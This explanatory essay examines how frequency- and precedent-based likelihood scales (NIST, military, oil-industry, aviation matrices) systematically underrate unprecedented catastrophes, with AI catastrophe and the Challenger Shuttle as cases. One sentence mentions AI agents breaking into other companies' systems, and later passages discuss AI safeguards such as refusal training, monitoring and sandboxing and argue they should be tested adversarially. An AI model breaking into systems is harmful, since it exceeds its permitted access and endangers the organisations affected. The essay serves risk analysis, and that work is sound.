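# How frequency-based likelihood scales rate catastrophes that have never happened

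## Likelihood scales, frequencies and one-off events

Risk assessors in government, engineering and business usually rate a danger on two scales, one for how likely it is and one for how much harm it would do. A likelihood scale divides the range from near-certain to near-impossible into a few likelihood bands, which many organisations describe as frequencies, such as "once a year" or "once in ten years". This works well for dangers that recur and leave records, such as disk errors, warehouse fires and vehicle accidents. It works much less well for unprecedented events, meaning events of a kind that has never been recorded. One example that governments and AI developers now have to rate is a catastrophe caused by an AI system. Assessors have no past frequency to look up but must still choose a band, and the lowest one looks like the obvious choice.

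The entry usually goes into a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood bands along one side and severity bands along the other, where each cell has a priority such as "low" or "high". Matrices are popular because they let an organisation compare different kinds of risk on one page. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and strongly recommended the risk matrix to companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AI that performs as well as people on a wide range of cognitive tasks). They chose techniques partly for their ability to handle unlikely, high-impact events, but warned that the whole set would not be enough for catastrophic risks from AI.

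### Three scales and their bands

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers threats to an organisation's information systems. *MIL-STD-882E* is the US Department of Defense's standard for finding and reducing hazards in military equipment. The New Zealand government offers a simpler scale in Digital.govt.nz's *Assess the likelihood of risks happening*. Their bands, from the top step down:

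| NIST (errors, accidents, acts of nature) | *MIL-STD-882E* (example figures) | Digital.govt.nz |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very High: more than 100 times a year | Frequent: probability of 1 in 10 or more | Almost certain: expected within 1 to 6 months |
| High: 10 to 100 times a year | Probable: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Highly probable: within 6 to 12 months |
| Moderate: 1 to 10 times a year | Occasional: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Possible: within 12 to 36 months |
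| Low: less than once a year, more than once every 10 years | Remote: 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Possible but unlikely: within 3 to 5 years |
| Very Low: less than once every 10 years | Improbable: below 1 in 1,000,000 | Almost never: not expected within 5 years |

NIST rates deliberate attacks on a separate scale that uses only words, and its lowest level is an adversary who is "highly unlikely" to act. The military figures in the table come from an appendix that is guidance, not a requirement, and the military standard has a sixth level, Eliminated, for hazards that designers have removed. New Zealand assessors may rate the skill an attacker would need instead of the timeframe. Other scales, such as the oil industry's, use no timeframe and rate an event by whether anyone in the industry has heard of it happening.

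The guidance for these scales allows for missing records. NIST explains in a footnote that its "likelihood" is a score assessors assign from evidence, experience and expert judgment, not a likelihood in the statistical sense. The Department of Defense prefers data on rates where "appropriate and representative" data exist, and otherwise tells assessors to rely on the verbal descriptions ("unlikely, but possible to occur in the life of an item"). Digital.govt.nz warns that a lack of frequency data does not make the likelihood low. This advice is sensible, but an assessor who follows it must still express the judgment in one of the five bands.

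### A frequency and a degree of belief

NIST's bottom band reads in full "highly unlikely to occur; or occurs less than once every 10 years". The "or" joins a single-event probability to a frequency. A single-event probability is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that a particular event will happen within a stated period. A frequency is how often an event occurs per unit of time or per opportunity, over many repetitions. Risk analysts call both "probability", and Aven (2010) describes them as alternative readings that an analyst has to choose between.

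Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, tried to settle the dispute by giving each idea its own word. They used "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials, which could in principle be measured even if the trials are only imagined, and "probability" for a state of knowledge. A state of knowledge has no obvious unit, so they used frequency to define one. If a blindfolded person draws one coupon from a basket of 1,000 well-mixed coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000, a probability of 0.632 is the confidence you would have that the number will be 632 or less. Someone who gives a horse a 0.632 probability of winning tomorrow has that same confidence in the horse, even if the race is never run again.

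A probability can describe an event that happens once or never. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, gives a mission to Mars as an example of a "one shot" situation, where the useful number is the degree of confidence that the mission will succeed. He and Garrick had earlier argued that, by their definitions, probability is the only tool left when there is too little data, although people often give too little data as a reason for not using it.

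Kaplan and Garrick answer the objection that a degree of belief is just somebody's opinion by quoting the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that two reasoners with the same total background knowledge must assign the same probability. The number would then depend on the evidence and not on the person. This is attractive as a principle, but it poorly describes experts rating a catastrophe without precedent, because no two of them share the same background knowledge, and that knowledge matters more when direct evidence is scarcer.

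### Converting one into the other

Where an event does recur at a steady rate, a simple formula turns its frequency into the probability of at least one occurrence in a given period. Write λ for the average number of events per year and t for the number of years:

P = 1 − exp(−λt)

If a period of length t is divided into n short slices, the chance of an event in each slice is about λt/n, where λ is the average rate of events. The chance of no event in any slice is then about (1 − λt/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−λt) as the slices get shorter. The chance of at least one event is therefore 1 − exp(−λt).

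"Once a decade" means λ = 0.1 per year. The formula gives a probability of 1 − exp(−0.1), or about 9.5%, in one year and 1 − exp(−0.5), or about 39%, in five years. In ten years the probability is about 63%, so a once-a-decade event is far from certain to occur in any given decade. For very short periods or very rare events, P is almost equal to λt, so people can treat the two as the same with little error.

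The average wait for a once-a-decade event is ten years, and the event becomes more likely than not only after about seven. The New Zealand scale therefore puts it under "Almost never", whether "expected" refers to the average wait or to the point where the event becomes more likely than not. Yet the event has a 39% chance of happening within the five years that define the band. On NIST's frequency wording, the upper limit of the lowest band is a 9.5% chance per year, so a disaster with a 9% chance of striking in the next twelve months would count as Very Low.

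The formula holds only if the rate is constant and the occurrences are independent, so that one event (or a long quiet spell) doesn't change the chance of the next. Even ordinary machinery can violate these conditions. *Some Limitations of Frequency as a Component of Risk* (2009) reviews two common meanings of frequency, the average number of occurrences per year and the reciprocal of the mean time between failures. If a part wears out almost exactly ten years after installation, both definitions give a frequency of 0.1 a year, and the formula gives a 9.5% chance of failure in the first year. The true chance is close to zero in the first year and close to one in the tenth.

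Estimates also go wrong when conditions change. Suppose a danger has a rate of 0.01 a year now, or "once in a hundred years", and the rate doubles every year because the technology behind it is spreading. An assessor who puts today's rate into the formula 1 − e^(−λt) gets a 4.9% chance of at least one event in the next five years. Replacing λt with the sum of the five yearly rates (0.01 + 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 0.31) gives 27%.

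A rate is an average over many occurrences, so an event that can happen only once, or that would change the world so much that nothing afterwards counts as a repeat, has no λ to estimate. One can still use the formula to convert a probability into a rate. A 10% chance of a catastrophe at some point in the next 20 years corresponds to a constant rate of about 0.0053 a year, or once in 190 years. The arithmetic is correct, but "once in 190 years" makes the catastrophe sound remote, and the original judgment covered only the next 20 years.

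### Which past cases count, and how sure anyone is of the rate

Every frequency depends on a reference class, the set of past cases with which an assessor groups an event to estimate its frequency. *MIL-STD-882E* defines a frequency as the number of mishaps, actual or expected, divided by an exposure such as missile firings, flight hours, miles driven or years of service. The standard describes each band for both an individual item and a whole fleet, which is useful because the chance of a mishap grows with the number of items. If a fault has a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying a given vehicle during its working life, the likelihood for that vehicle is Remote. For a fleet of 20,000, the expected number of losses is 0.2, and the chance of at least one is about 18%.

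The figure of 1 in 100,000 also depends on which vehicles engineers count. They might use all military vehicles, vehicles of the same family, or those that serve in the desert, and each class would give a different number. The estimates may be close together for a vehicle, but they are not for an AI catastrophe. The count of catastrophes is zero if the class is "AI models released so far" and something else if it is "powerful new technologies" or "industrial disasters", so the assessor's choice of class largely determines the answer.

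Uncertainty about how often an event happens is different from chance variation. Someone who tosses a fair coin knows the frequency of heads but still cannot predict the next toss. Specialists call this aleatory uncertainty. Someone who tosses a bent coin for the first time also doesn't know the frequency, and this is epistemic uncertainty. A thousand practice tosses would remove nearly all of the epistemic uncertainty but leave the chance in each toss unchanged. A likelihood band such as "once in ten years or less" expresses only chance variation at some rate, so an assessor who has no idea of the rate writes down the same words as one who has measured it.

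Kaplan and Garrick dealt with this using a "probability of frequency", in which the analyst treats the frequency as a real but unknown number and draws a probability curve over its possible values. The curve is wide when evidence is scant and narrows towards a spike as evidence accumulates.

A single likelihood band can hide most of the risk, as an invented example shows. An analyst thinks it 60% likely that a certain accident has a rate of once in a million years, 30% likely that the rate is once in a thousand years, and 10% likely that the safety argument is wrong and the rate is once in five years. Asked for the most plausible band, the analyst picks the lowest, which covers the first two cases, with 90% confidence. But the chance of the accident in the coming year is the weighted average of all three cases, about 1.8%, and more than 98% of that comes from the third case, which the chosen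 band leaves out.

Kaplan considered this format the most general and powerful way to express likelihood, but he limited it to situations that repeat or that one can imagine repeating as a thought experiment. That limit matters a lot for an unprecedented event, because imagining a thousand runs of the coming decade means deciding what stays fixed from run to run, such as the technology, the laws or the people in charge. This is the same problem as choosing a reference class. Where no set of imagined runs seems natural, it is probably more honest to give a single-event probability and note how little supports it.

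Kaplan and Garrick also considered dangers that nobody has listed. They defined a risk analysis as a set of scenarios, each with a likelihood and a consequence. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, an analysis of nuclear power plants, had objected that any such list is incomplete. Kaplan and Garrick agreed, but they rejected the conclusion that society should build no reactors, because every alternative also has unlisted scenarios. They proposed adding a row called "other" to the list, with a probability like any other row. One piece of evidence about that row is always available, which is that nothing in it has happened yet. The Space Shuttle's early flights later raised the question of how much such a record is worth.

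### Counting opportunities instead of years

Mike Barwise, an information risk consultant writing for BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, objects to measuring likelihood by time because, he argues, many events do not depend on how much time passes. His example is a golfer who scores a hole in one every 50 drives on average. Her probability of a hole in one is 1/50 per drive whether she plays daily or twice a year, but the number she scores per month depends on how often she plays. Barwise instead uses the definition of the eighteenth-century mathematician Abraham de Moivre, in which probability is the number of times an event is expected to happen divided by the number of opportunities for it to happen. The assessor therefore has to work out what the event depends on and count that.

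Barwise also notes that people tend to read time-based bands as if the clock started at the moment of assessment, so they mistakenly dismiss a once-in-ten-years event when planning a one-year project, even though it could happen today. He puts the chance on any given day at about 1 in 3,652, or 0.027%, which he thinks is more informative than "once in ten years". He doesn't want to replace numbers with words either, and cites research on the verbal scale of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which people took "very unlikely", officially 10%, to mean anything from 3% to 76%.

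The objection is sound for many risks, and the military standard has long allowed for it by counting firings and flight hours. If opportunities increase tenfold in a year, the yearly frequency does too, and a calendar scale hides the fact that each opportunity is as safe as before. For an event that has never occurred, however, both the numerator and the denominator of a rate per opportunity are problematic.

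A frequency is the number of times an event has happened divided by the number of opportunities it had to happen. For an unprecedented event, the first number is zero, so the frequency is also zero, which would make every such event impossible. De Moivre's wording avoids this by using the number of times an event is *expected* to happen, but without a record, that expected number is what the assessor is trying to find. The number of opportunities is also hard to settle. An opportunity for an AI catastrophe might be each new model, each company that deploys one, each task an AI agent carries out, or each day that such systems run. The same history could therefore be described as a clean record over 100 models or over a billion tasks, and the second sounds much more reassuring.

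Barwise wants assessors to replace frequency bands with a linear scale from 0 to 100%, stating the probability at the time of assessment. This scale can rate one-off events, but it does little to separate the rare ones, because 1% and 0.0001% are at almost the same point on it.

### How much fits into the lowest band

Barwise argues that bands spanning a factor of ten are too coarse, because each cell of the matrix then covers risks that differ by a factor of up to 100. The lowest band on NIST's scale, "less than once every 10 years", is far coarser because it has no lower limit. It includes both an event expected once in 11 years and one expected once in a million years. The first has an 8.7% chance of happening in the next year and a 37% chance in the next five. The second has a 0.0001% chance in the next year. Their rates differ by a factor of about 91,000, while NIST's three middle bands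 together span a factor of 1,000, from once in ten years to 100 times a year. If each event would kill a million people, the average toll is about 91,000 deaths a year for the first and one death a year for the second.

The matrix then treats the two alike. *MIL-STD-882E* rates an Improbable, Catastrophic accident as a Medium risk, and requires the equipment's users to formally concur only in accepting Serious or High risks. NIST first combines the likelihood that an accident happens with the likelihood that it then does harm, and combines the result with the level of impact. If an accident in the lowest band would almost certainly do harm once it happened, its overall likelihood is Low and its risk can be no higher than Moderate, even with the gravest impact. If harm would be unlikely to follow, the overall likelihood is Very Low and the gravest impact makes only a Low risk. NIST also lets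 an organisation name levels of likelihood that need no further consideration, and one that sets this threshold at Very Low will stop considering the once-in-11-years catastrophe as well.

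## The oil industry's risk matrix and the band for events never heard of

Oil and gas companies often rate an accident's likelihood by whether it has happened before and, if so, how close to their own operations. The assessor needs only some knowledge of past accidents. The lowest band is usually "never heard of in the industry", so every unprecedented event goes there, however likely anyone thinks it is.

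### The columns and rows

The published model is an offshore safety standard known by its number, ISO 17776. ISO's *Petroleum and natural gas industries* (2000) has an example matrix in an annex, with four likelihood columns. (ISO is the International Organization for Standardization.) Oil companies commonly use a five-column version. The wording varies a little between companies, but it usually runs like this:

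| Common five-column version | ISO's example of 2000 |
| --- | --- |
| Never heard of in the industry | No such column |
| Heard of in the industry | Has occurred in the exploration and production industry |
| Has happened in the organisation, or more than once per year in the industry | Has occurred in the operating company |
| Has happened at the location, or more than once per year in the organisation | Occurred several times a year in the operating company |
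| Has happened more than once per year at the location | Occurred several times a year in the location |

ISO's own example therefore has no place for an event that nobody has heard of. An assessor would have to leave it off the matrix and deal with it some other way, which may well be better than giving it the lowest rating.

ISO's severity rows run from 0 to 5. For people, they are zero injury, slight injury, minor injury, major injury, single fatality and multiple fatalities. The parallel scales for assets, the environment and reputation end in extensive damage, massive effect and major international impact, respectively. The top row has no upper limit, so a helicopter crash that kills four people and a catastrophe that kills a million belong in the same row.

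The grid divides risks into three groups. Companies manage the mildest "for continued improvement", add risk-reducing measures for the middle group, and treat the worst as failing their screening criteria, so only senior management may accept them. ISO offers this as a general indication and tells companies to draw up their own matrices. Its example includes no treatment for multiple deaths from an event never heard of, so each company that adds the fifth column has to choose one.

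Matrices elsewhere tend to give that corner a middling priority. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a guide for people who manage military equipment, reproduces a matrix from an older British defence standard that has four risk classes, A to D. A Catastrophic accident of Incredible likelihood, the lowest likelihood level, is in class C, as is a Negligible accident of Probable likelihood.

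ISO withdrew the 2000 edition in 2016 and replaced it with *Petroleum and natural gas industries* (2016), which has a new subtitle about managing major accident hazards in the design of new installations. The older kind of matrix still circulates, and the Ministry of Defence includes an ISO 17776 matrix among its examples.

### The day before the first accident

Even on the day before the first accident of its kind, "never heard of in the industry" is the correct rating. An assessor who had found the fault and warned that an accident was close would still have to choose that column, because the rating depends on whether such an accident has happened before.

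The rating changes only after the accident, and how far it moves depends on where the assessor works. At the site of the accident, it goes from "never heard of in the industry" to "has happened at the location". For a company with identical equipment on another continent, it moves up one column, to "heard of in the industry", although both companies faced the same danger the day before. Owners tend to inspect and repair their equipment after an accident, so the rating can rise even when the danger has fallen.

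The lowest column also doesn't depend on how old the industry is. Suppose a kind of accident happens at a steady rate of once in ten years across an industry. An industry that is two years old has an 82% chance of never having seen one, while an industry that is 50 years old has a chance of under 1%. A short clean record is therefore very weak evidence of a low rate compared with a long one, but both put the accident in the same column. The industry that builds AI agents is much closer to two years old than to 50.

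The lowest column is correct for most of the events in it, because most events nobody has heard of won't happen next year either. ISO's own example of a hazard that analysts can set aside for its very low frequency is an asteroid hitting the installation. But the same column would also hold the failure of a new type of valve that engineers have used for six months. The assessor may know that these events are different but has no way to record the difference.

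ISO partly guards against this. It urges care when companies screen out events with low probability and high consequences, and it warns that staff experience alone is unlikely to be enough for novel systems. For example, experience from benign tropical waters should not generally be the basis for judging arctic installations. ISO also calls feedback from near misses essential, but a near miss can't move an accident out of the "never heard of" column, because the accident still hasn't happened.

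If an industry raises the likelihood rating of an ordinary accident only after one has happened, that first accident does damage, but the industry survives and can learn from it. For a society-wide catastrophe, the rating would rise only after the harm the assessment was meant to prevent.

### Describing the event more widely or more narrowly

Whether anyone has heard of an event depends on how the assessor describes it. A blowout, an uncontrolled release of oil or gas from a well, is well known in the industry. INERIS, the French institute for industrial risks, puts the frequency at 1.3 per 1,000 workovers (repairs to existing wells). That is about 60 times the frequency during offshore wireline work, in which crews lower tools into the well on a cable, so the wireline figure is roughly 1 in 46,000 operations. An operator that does 200 of each a year would expect a workover blowout about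 every four years and a wireline blowout about every 230 years.

An assessor who describes an event as a "blowout" has to choose a high likelihood column, but one who describes it as a "blowout during wireline work on a gas well of this design under arctic ice" may truthfully choose the lowest, because nobody has heard of that exact event. Any accident can be described in enough detail that it has no precedent.

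The Ministry of Defence calls a version of this "accident splitting", in which an analyst defines one safety issue as two or more accidents that each appear less risky. If the operator above divided its workover blowouts into 20 equally likely variants, by cause and type of well, each would occur about once in 77 years, and the rating on NIST's scale would drop from Low to Very Low. The total risk would be the same, but the ministry points out that a matrix presents issues one at a time and doesn't help people see the total.

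The same problem is acute for AI catastrophes. "Faulty software contributes to deaths" has precedents. "An AI agent breaks into another company's systems" had none until several cases occurred in 2026. "An AI system causes a million deaths" has none. All three could describe stages of one accident, so an assessor could rate it in the lowest column or a higher one, depending on the description chosen. This is the reference class problem again, except that here the choice of class determines the band directly, without an estimate in between.

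Childs (2022), in *Risk Assessment Matrices*, a paper for the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Hazards 32 conference, gives process engineers tests for whether a past accident matches the one they are rating. They should compare how flammable or toxic the materials are, the temperature and pressure, and the ways the equipment can fail, and check whether the earlier plant had equivalent safeguards. An engineer can look all of this up for a gas plant, but AI has no comparable list that everyone accepts. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that rapid technological change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus, and that most AI risk standards date from before general-purpose systems.

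### Aviation's second-lowest step

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, uses a scale that joins a forecast to a record. The example table in ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2023) comes from its safety management manual:

| Step | Forecast | Record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 Frequent | Likely to occur many times | Has occurred frequently |
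| 4 Occasional | Likely to occur sometimes | Has occurred infrequently |
| 3 Remote | Unlikely to occur, but possible | Has occurred rarely |
| 2 Improbable | Very unlikely to occur | Not known to have occurred |
| 1 Extremely improbable | Almost inconceivable that the event will occur | None given |

In ICAO's table, "not known to have occurred" describes Improbable, one step above the bottom. To choose the lowest band, an assessor must believe that the event is almost inconceivable, and a lack of precedent is not enough. This improves on the oil industry's scale but still sets a ceiling, because every band above Improbable includes a past occurrence. Engineers who think an unprecedented accident is "likely to occur sometimes" would choose Occasional based on their forecast but Improbable based on the record, and the table has no rule for deciding between them. ICAO calls the table an example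 and says organisations should adapt it to their own needs.

ICAO's example criteria class a Catastrophic accident as "tolerable" at both Improbable and Extremely improbable. An organisation can accept the risk given its mitigation, though this may need a management decision. At Remote, the same accident is "intolerable", and the organisation must act immediately or stop the activity. Read literally, the criteria mean that the first accident of its kind turns an activity that managers could tolerate into one that they must fix or halt. A Hazardous accident, the next severity down, is tolerable at Improbable and "acceptable as is" at Extremely improbable.

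Local government has similar scales. Dover District Council's *Risk Assessment matrix*, from south-east England, has six steps, and the top five all describe events that have happened before or have been known to occur. The lowest, Very Unlikely, is for an event that "has never happened before" and that there is no reason to think will happen this time. The scale has no step for an event that has never happened but that people have good reason to expect, which is what warnings about new technology usually describe.

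### The case for asking about precedent

People keep using these scales for good reasons. Childs argues that "heard of in industry" may be less subjective than "unlikely", which helps different users give the same scenario the same rating. Readers gave the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's "very unlikely" a wide range of meanings, which supports his argument. Two people can settle whether an accident has happened by looking it up, without knowing any statistics. The scale also makes assessors look at the accident record, which is often the best evidence they have.

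The answer to a factual question is also harder to manipulate. ICAO reports that inspectors of aviation organisations often find users adjusting definitions or data so that a risk lands in the green zone and needs no action. The Ministry of Defence likewise warns that experts who know the matrix may lean, consciously or not, towards estimates that attract less scrutiny. A scale worded in terms of precedent limits this for familiar accidents, but it gives an unprecedented one a low rating without anyone having to argue for it. Agreement between assessors then means very little, because they would all choose the lowest column for both the asteroid and the new valve.

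The rating also depends on what the assessor has heard. Childs notes that users need a reasonable amount of corporate memory, meaning knowledge of incidents at their own site and in the wider organisation, as well as experience of the industry beyond it. He adds that companies may share incidents more consistently internally than externally. An accident that one company kept quiet is "never heard of" for everyone else. In a young industry with few firms, a secretive developer could keep its competitors' likelihood ratings low as well as its own.

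Childs also considers greenfield sites, where nothing has been built yet. Bands such as "heard of at the location" are not appropriate there, since no accident can have happened at a plant that doesn't exist. He says the wording needs further thought but suggests no replacement. An assessor can still ask about other sites in the company or the industry, unless the whole technology is new.

He does discuss defining each band in three ways at once, with a detailed description ("heard of in industry"), a simple one ("unlikely") and a frequency, such as once per 10,000 to 100,000 years. In his view, this may give the most consistent results, but the definitions can conflict, and the organisation's procedure should state what to do in that case. The definitions will often conflict for an unprecedented event. If nobody has heard of an accident but engineers estimate its frequency at once in 50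 years, it falls in the lowest band by description and a much higher one by frequency.

Assessors should probably let a precedent raise a rating but not let the lack of one lower it. The estimate of once in 50 years would then stand. The Ministry of Defence usefully suggests plotting a risk with error bars instead of as a single point when the estimate is shaky. A new kind of accident might then span three or four columns, which would show senior managers how little the assessors knew. The ministry also holds that a matrix should never be the only technique for complex or high-consequence issues, and Childs doubts that a matrix is a proportionate method even for accidents that kill people outside the plant fence.

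### Judging likelihood without a record

Digital.govt.nz advises that missing frequency data does not make a likelihood low. That advice can't be applied to the oil industry's scale, where the lowest band means that an event has no known precedent. It needs a scale that rates something other than past events, such as the New Zealand option of rating the skill an attacker would need. On that scale, a weakness in an information system that anyone could exploit without specialist skills is "Almost certain", and one that is merely difficult to exploit is "Almost never".

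An assessor can change such a rating before the first attack. If a new AI model let beginners carry out an attack that used to need significant skills, the assessor could raise the rating from "Possible but unlikely" towards "Almost certain". However, ease is only part of likelihood, because many harmful acts are easy but rarely attempted. The method also needs an attacker, so it doesn't suit accidents. The guidance lets assessors use skills, timeframe or both, so the conflict Childs describes returns whenever an attack is easy but has no expected date.

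A mistaken lowest rating is serious on this scale. Digital.govt.nz's *Using risk scales and matrices for your organisation* requires the lowest probability to be acceptable even for the highest impact, since otherwise every activity with a severe possible outcome would exceed the organisation's appetite for risk. This reasoning is sound if the lowest rating is right, but if an assessor chose it because there were no records, the organisation has accepted a catastrophic risk of unknown probability. However, the example matrix in Digital.govt.nz's *Find the initial risk ratings* colours the cell for lowest probability and highest impact orange.

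### Rating the controls instead

In its blog post *Risk Tip*, the consultancy Paladin Risk shares Barwise's objection to time-based scales. It argues that the likelihood of events such as an explosion at a fuel depot or a patient receiving the wrong medicine should be rated by how well the organisation's controls work, without using the record of past events. On its scale, "Rare" means that all controls are strong with no gaps, "Unlikely" that most are strong, "Possible" that some need improvement, "Likely" that most are weak, and "Almost certain" that all are extremely weak or absent.

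The post compares two restaurants that might serve contaminated food. At one, all six controls are effective, including staff training, refrigerator maintenance and checks on cooking temperatures. At the other, two are effective, two partially effective and two ineffective, and Paladin Risk concludes that contamination is significantly more likely there. The second restaurant could be rated this way before anyone had fallen ill, and the list of controls shows its owner what to fix. Its exact band is less clear, because it depends on whether partially effective controls count as weak. If they do, four of the six are weak and the rating is "Likely". Otherwise, it may be only "Possible".

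Strength of controls is not the same as likelihood, however, because it leaves out how often something tests the controls. No offshore platform has any control against an asteroid, so an asteroid strike is "Almost certain" on this scale. Controls can also cause accidents. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines reinforced their cockpit doors, and an assessor of hijacking risk would have been right to rate such a door as a strong control. ICAO links these doors to the Germanwings crash of 2015, in which a co-pilot locked the captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain.

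The restaurant example also relies on a record of past accidents, which new technologies lack. People know that refrigeration prevents food poisoning because many kitchens have done without it and their customers became ill. The rating therefore still depends on the past frequency of accidents, as evidence that each control works. AI developers' safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its actions or running it in an isolated environment, have only a short record, mostly with models weaker than the next one. An assessor who calls these safeguards strong because nothing terrible has happened is still relying on the lack of precedent.

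Two rules from the other guidance would make control ratings safer to use. Digital.govt.nz tells assessors to first rate a risk as if no controls were in place, so that a later, lower rating shows how much depends on the safeguards. ICAO says a safeguard shouldn't lower a rating until it is complete, which for a training programme means until the last person has finished the course. A natural extension for AI would be to call a safeguard strong only after skilled people have tried hard to defeat it on the model in question, and to repeat the test with each new model.

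## The Space Shuttle before 1986: what 24 flights without a loss could show

By January 1986 NASA had flown the Space Shuttle 24 times without losing a vehicle or a crew. On the 25th flight, hot gas burned through the rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of Challenger's two solid-fuel rocket boosters. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts. Before the accident, NASA's assessors, like anyone who rates an unprecedented event, had a record with no occurrences of the event.

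*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the 1986 report of the Rogers Commission (the presidential inquiry into the Challenger accident), gives estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle that range from about 1 in 100 per flight to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lower ones from management. At 1 in 100,000, Feynman noted, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

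### How each side reached its figure

NASA needed an estimate of the Shuttle's failure rate because it planned to launch the Galileo probe to Jupiter with plutonium on board, and US rules required a safety review before any launch of nuclear material. *The Challenger Disaster* (1989), an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, traces the studies that followed. In the first, which ran from 1979 to 1982, the J. H. Wiggins Company found that earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically between once in 59 launches and once in 34. The committee supervising the contract judged that some of those motors were too old to be a fair guide and assumed a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for each booster. It also asked the company to consider 1 in 10,000, because NASA had improved the boosters' design and manufacture to make them fit for crews. Teledyne Energy Systems reanalysed the data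 for the Air Force in 1983, called the committee's figures arbitrary and concluded that the record suggested a rate of about 1 in 100.

The figure of 1 in 100,000 appeared in NASA's 1985 safety analysis. Analysts went through worksheets of possible failures and used their judgment to give each one a probability level. They assigned level 2 to a fracture in a booster's casing or joints, a failure much like the one that destroyed Challenger. A separate table equated that level with the word "remote" and a chance of 1 in 100,000.

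Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, defended the number before a House committee five weeks after the accident. He said that 1 in 1,000 was probably a little pessimistic and that the actual risk was 1 in 100,000, "and that is our design objective". He said NASA had relied on engineering judgment because it didn't feel that it had the statistical data. IEEE Spectrum blames NASA's own policy for the lack of data. During the Apollo programme, General Electric had estimated the chance of landing a man on the moon and returning him safely at under 5%, and NASA's administrator, fearing the effect on the public, ended the study. The agency then avoided numerical risk assessment and so did not collect the data it would have needed for one.

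The engineers' side started from a count by NASA's range safety officer of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, since early flights expose design errors that engineers then fix. He thought careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but doubted that 1 in 1,000 was achievable. Each Shuttle had two boosters, so even a rate of 1 in 100 per booster would mean losing about one Shuttle flight in 50 to booster failure alone.

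NASA officials disputed the reference class, replying that the count covered uncrewed rockets and that crewed missions had historically been far more successful. Feynman objected that the officials appealed to history when they called the risk low but would not use it to estimate the risk.

The engineers also disagreed among themselves. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the main engines, estimated the chance that the engines would cause a mission failure at 1 in 10,000. NASA's engineers at the Marshall center estimated 1 in 300, and an independent consultant estimated 1 or 2 in 100. Management again said 1 in 100,000. Feynman worked from the test record, in which the engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 of those failures in the first half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. Each engine runs for about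 500 seconds per mission, so his guess implies a rate of at least 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known problems that engineers had not solved.

### Three ways to read a record of zero losses

Dividing zero losses by 24 flights gives a risk of zero, which nobody believed. Statisticians have several better ways to estimate the risk, all of which start from the chance of seeing no losses. If every flight has the same risk p of being lost and the flights are independent, the chance of n flights without a loss is (1 − p)ⁿ.

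The rule of three puts an upper limit on p, the risk of a loss per flight, after n flights without one. The limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance, found by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the limit is roughly 3/n. For 24 flights that is 12.5%, and the exact solution is 11.7%. The Shuttle's record therefore ruled out, at the usual 95% level of confidence, only risks above about 12% per flight, because any higher risk would have produced such a record less than one time in 20. This limit is not a best estimate of the risk. Lowering it to management's 1 in 100,000 would have taken about 300,000 flights without a loss, or some 820 years at one a day.

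Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives a single estimate of p, the probability of a loss per flight. It assumes that before the first flight every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Each flight without a loss makes high values less plausible, and after 24 of them the weight on each value is proportional to (1 − p)²⁴. The weighted average of p is then 1/26, or about 3.8%. With s losses in n flights, the estimate is (s + 1)/(n + 2), as if there had been two extra flights, one safe and one lost.

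Treating all values of p as equally plausible does not make all values of the odds of a loss, or of the square root of p, equally plausible, so the conclusion depends on which quantity the analyst chooses to treat this way. The statistician Harold Jeffreys instead used a starting curve proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which leads to the same conclusions on any of these scales. It puts more weight near 0 and 1 than a flat curve does, and its estimate is (s + ½)/(n + 1). For 24 flights without a loss, that is 0.5/25, or 2%.

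Here are both estimates at four points in the Shuttle's history:

| Flights | Losses | Observed frequency | Laplace | Jeffreys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | none | 50% | 50% |
| 24 | 0 | 0% | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| 25 | 1 | 4.0% | 7.4% | 5.8% |
| 135 | 2 | 1.5% | 2.2% | 1.8% |

The weakness of both methods is that they use no engineering information. They give the first flight a 50% chance of disaster, as the top row shows, which no engineer would have done. Their starting curves also give almost no weight to management's view. Before the first flight, Laplace's assumption gives a 0.001% chance that the risk is 1 in 100,000 or lower, and Jeffreys's gives 0.2%. The starting curve hardly matters after many flights, as the bottom row shows, but after 24 flights without a loss it accounts for the whole difference between 3.8% and 2%.

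### Testing the two figures against each other

The 24 flights without a loss only slightly favoured management's estimate of the risk per flight, 1 in 100,000, over the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. A clean record had a 99.98% chance if management was right and a 79% chance (0.99²⁴) if the engineers were, so it was 1.27 times as likely on management's figure. Someone who started out undecided between the two should have moved from 50% to 56% in favour of management, and should still have given the next flight a 0.44% chance of ending in a loss, or about 1 in 230. It would have taken about 300 clean flights to make the record 20 times as likely on management's figure.

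The loss of Challenger was 1,000 times as likely on the engineers' figure as on management's. Someone who was undecided before the first flight would now favour the engineers' figure by nearly 800 to 1, because the one failure was much stronger evidence than the 24 successes combined.

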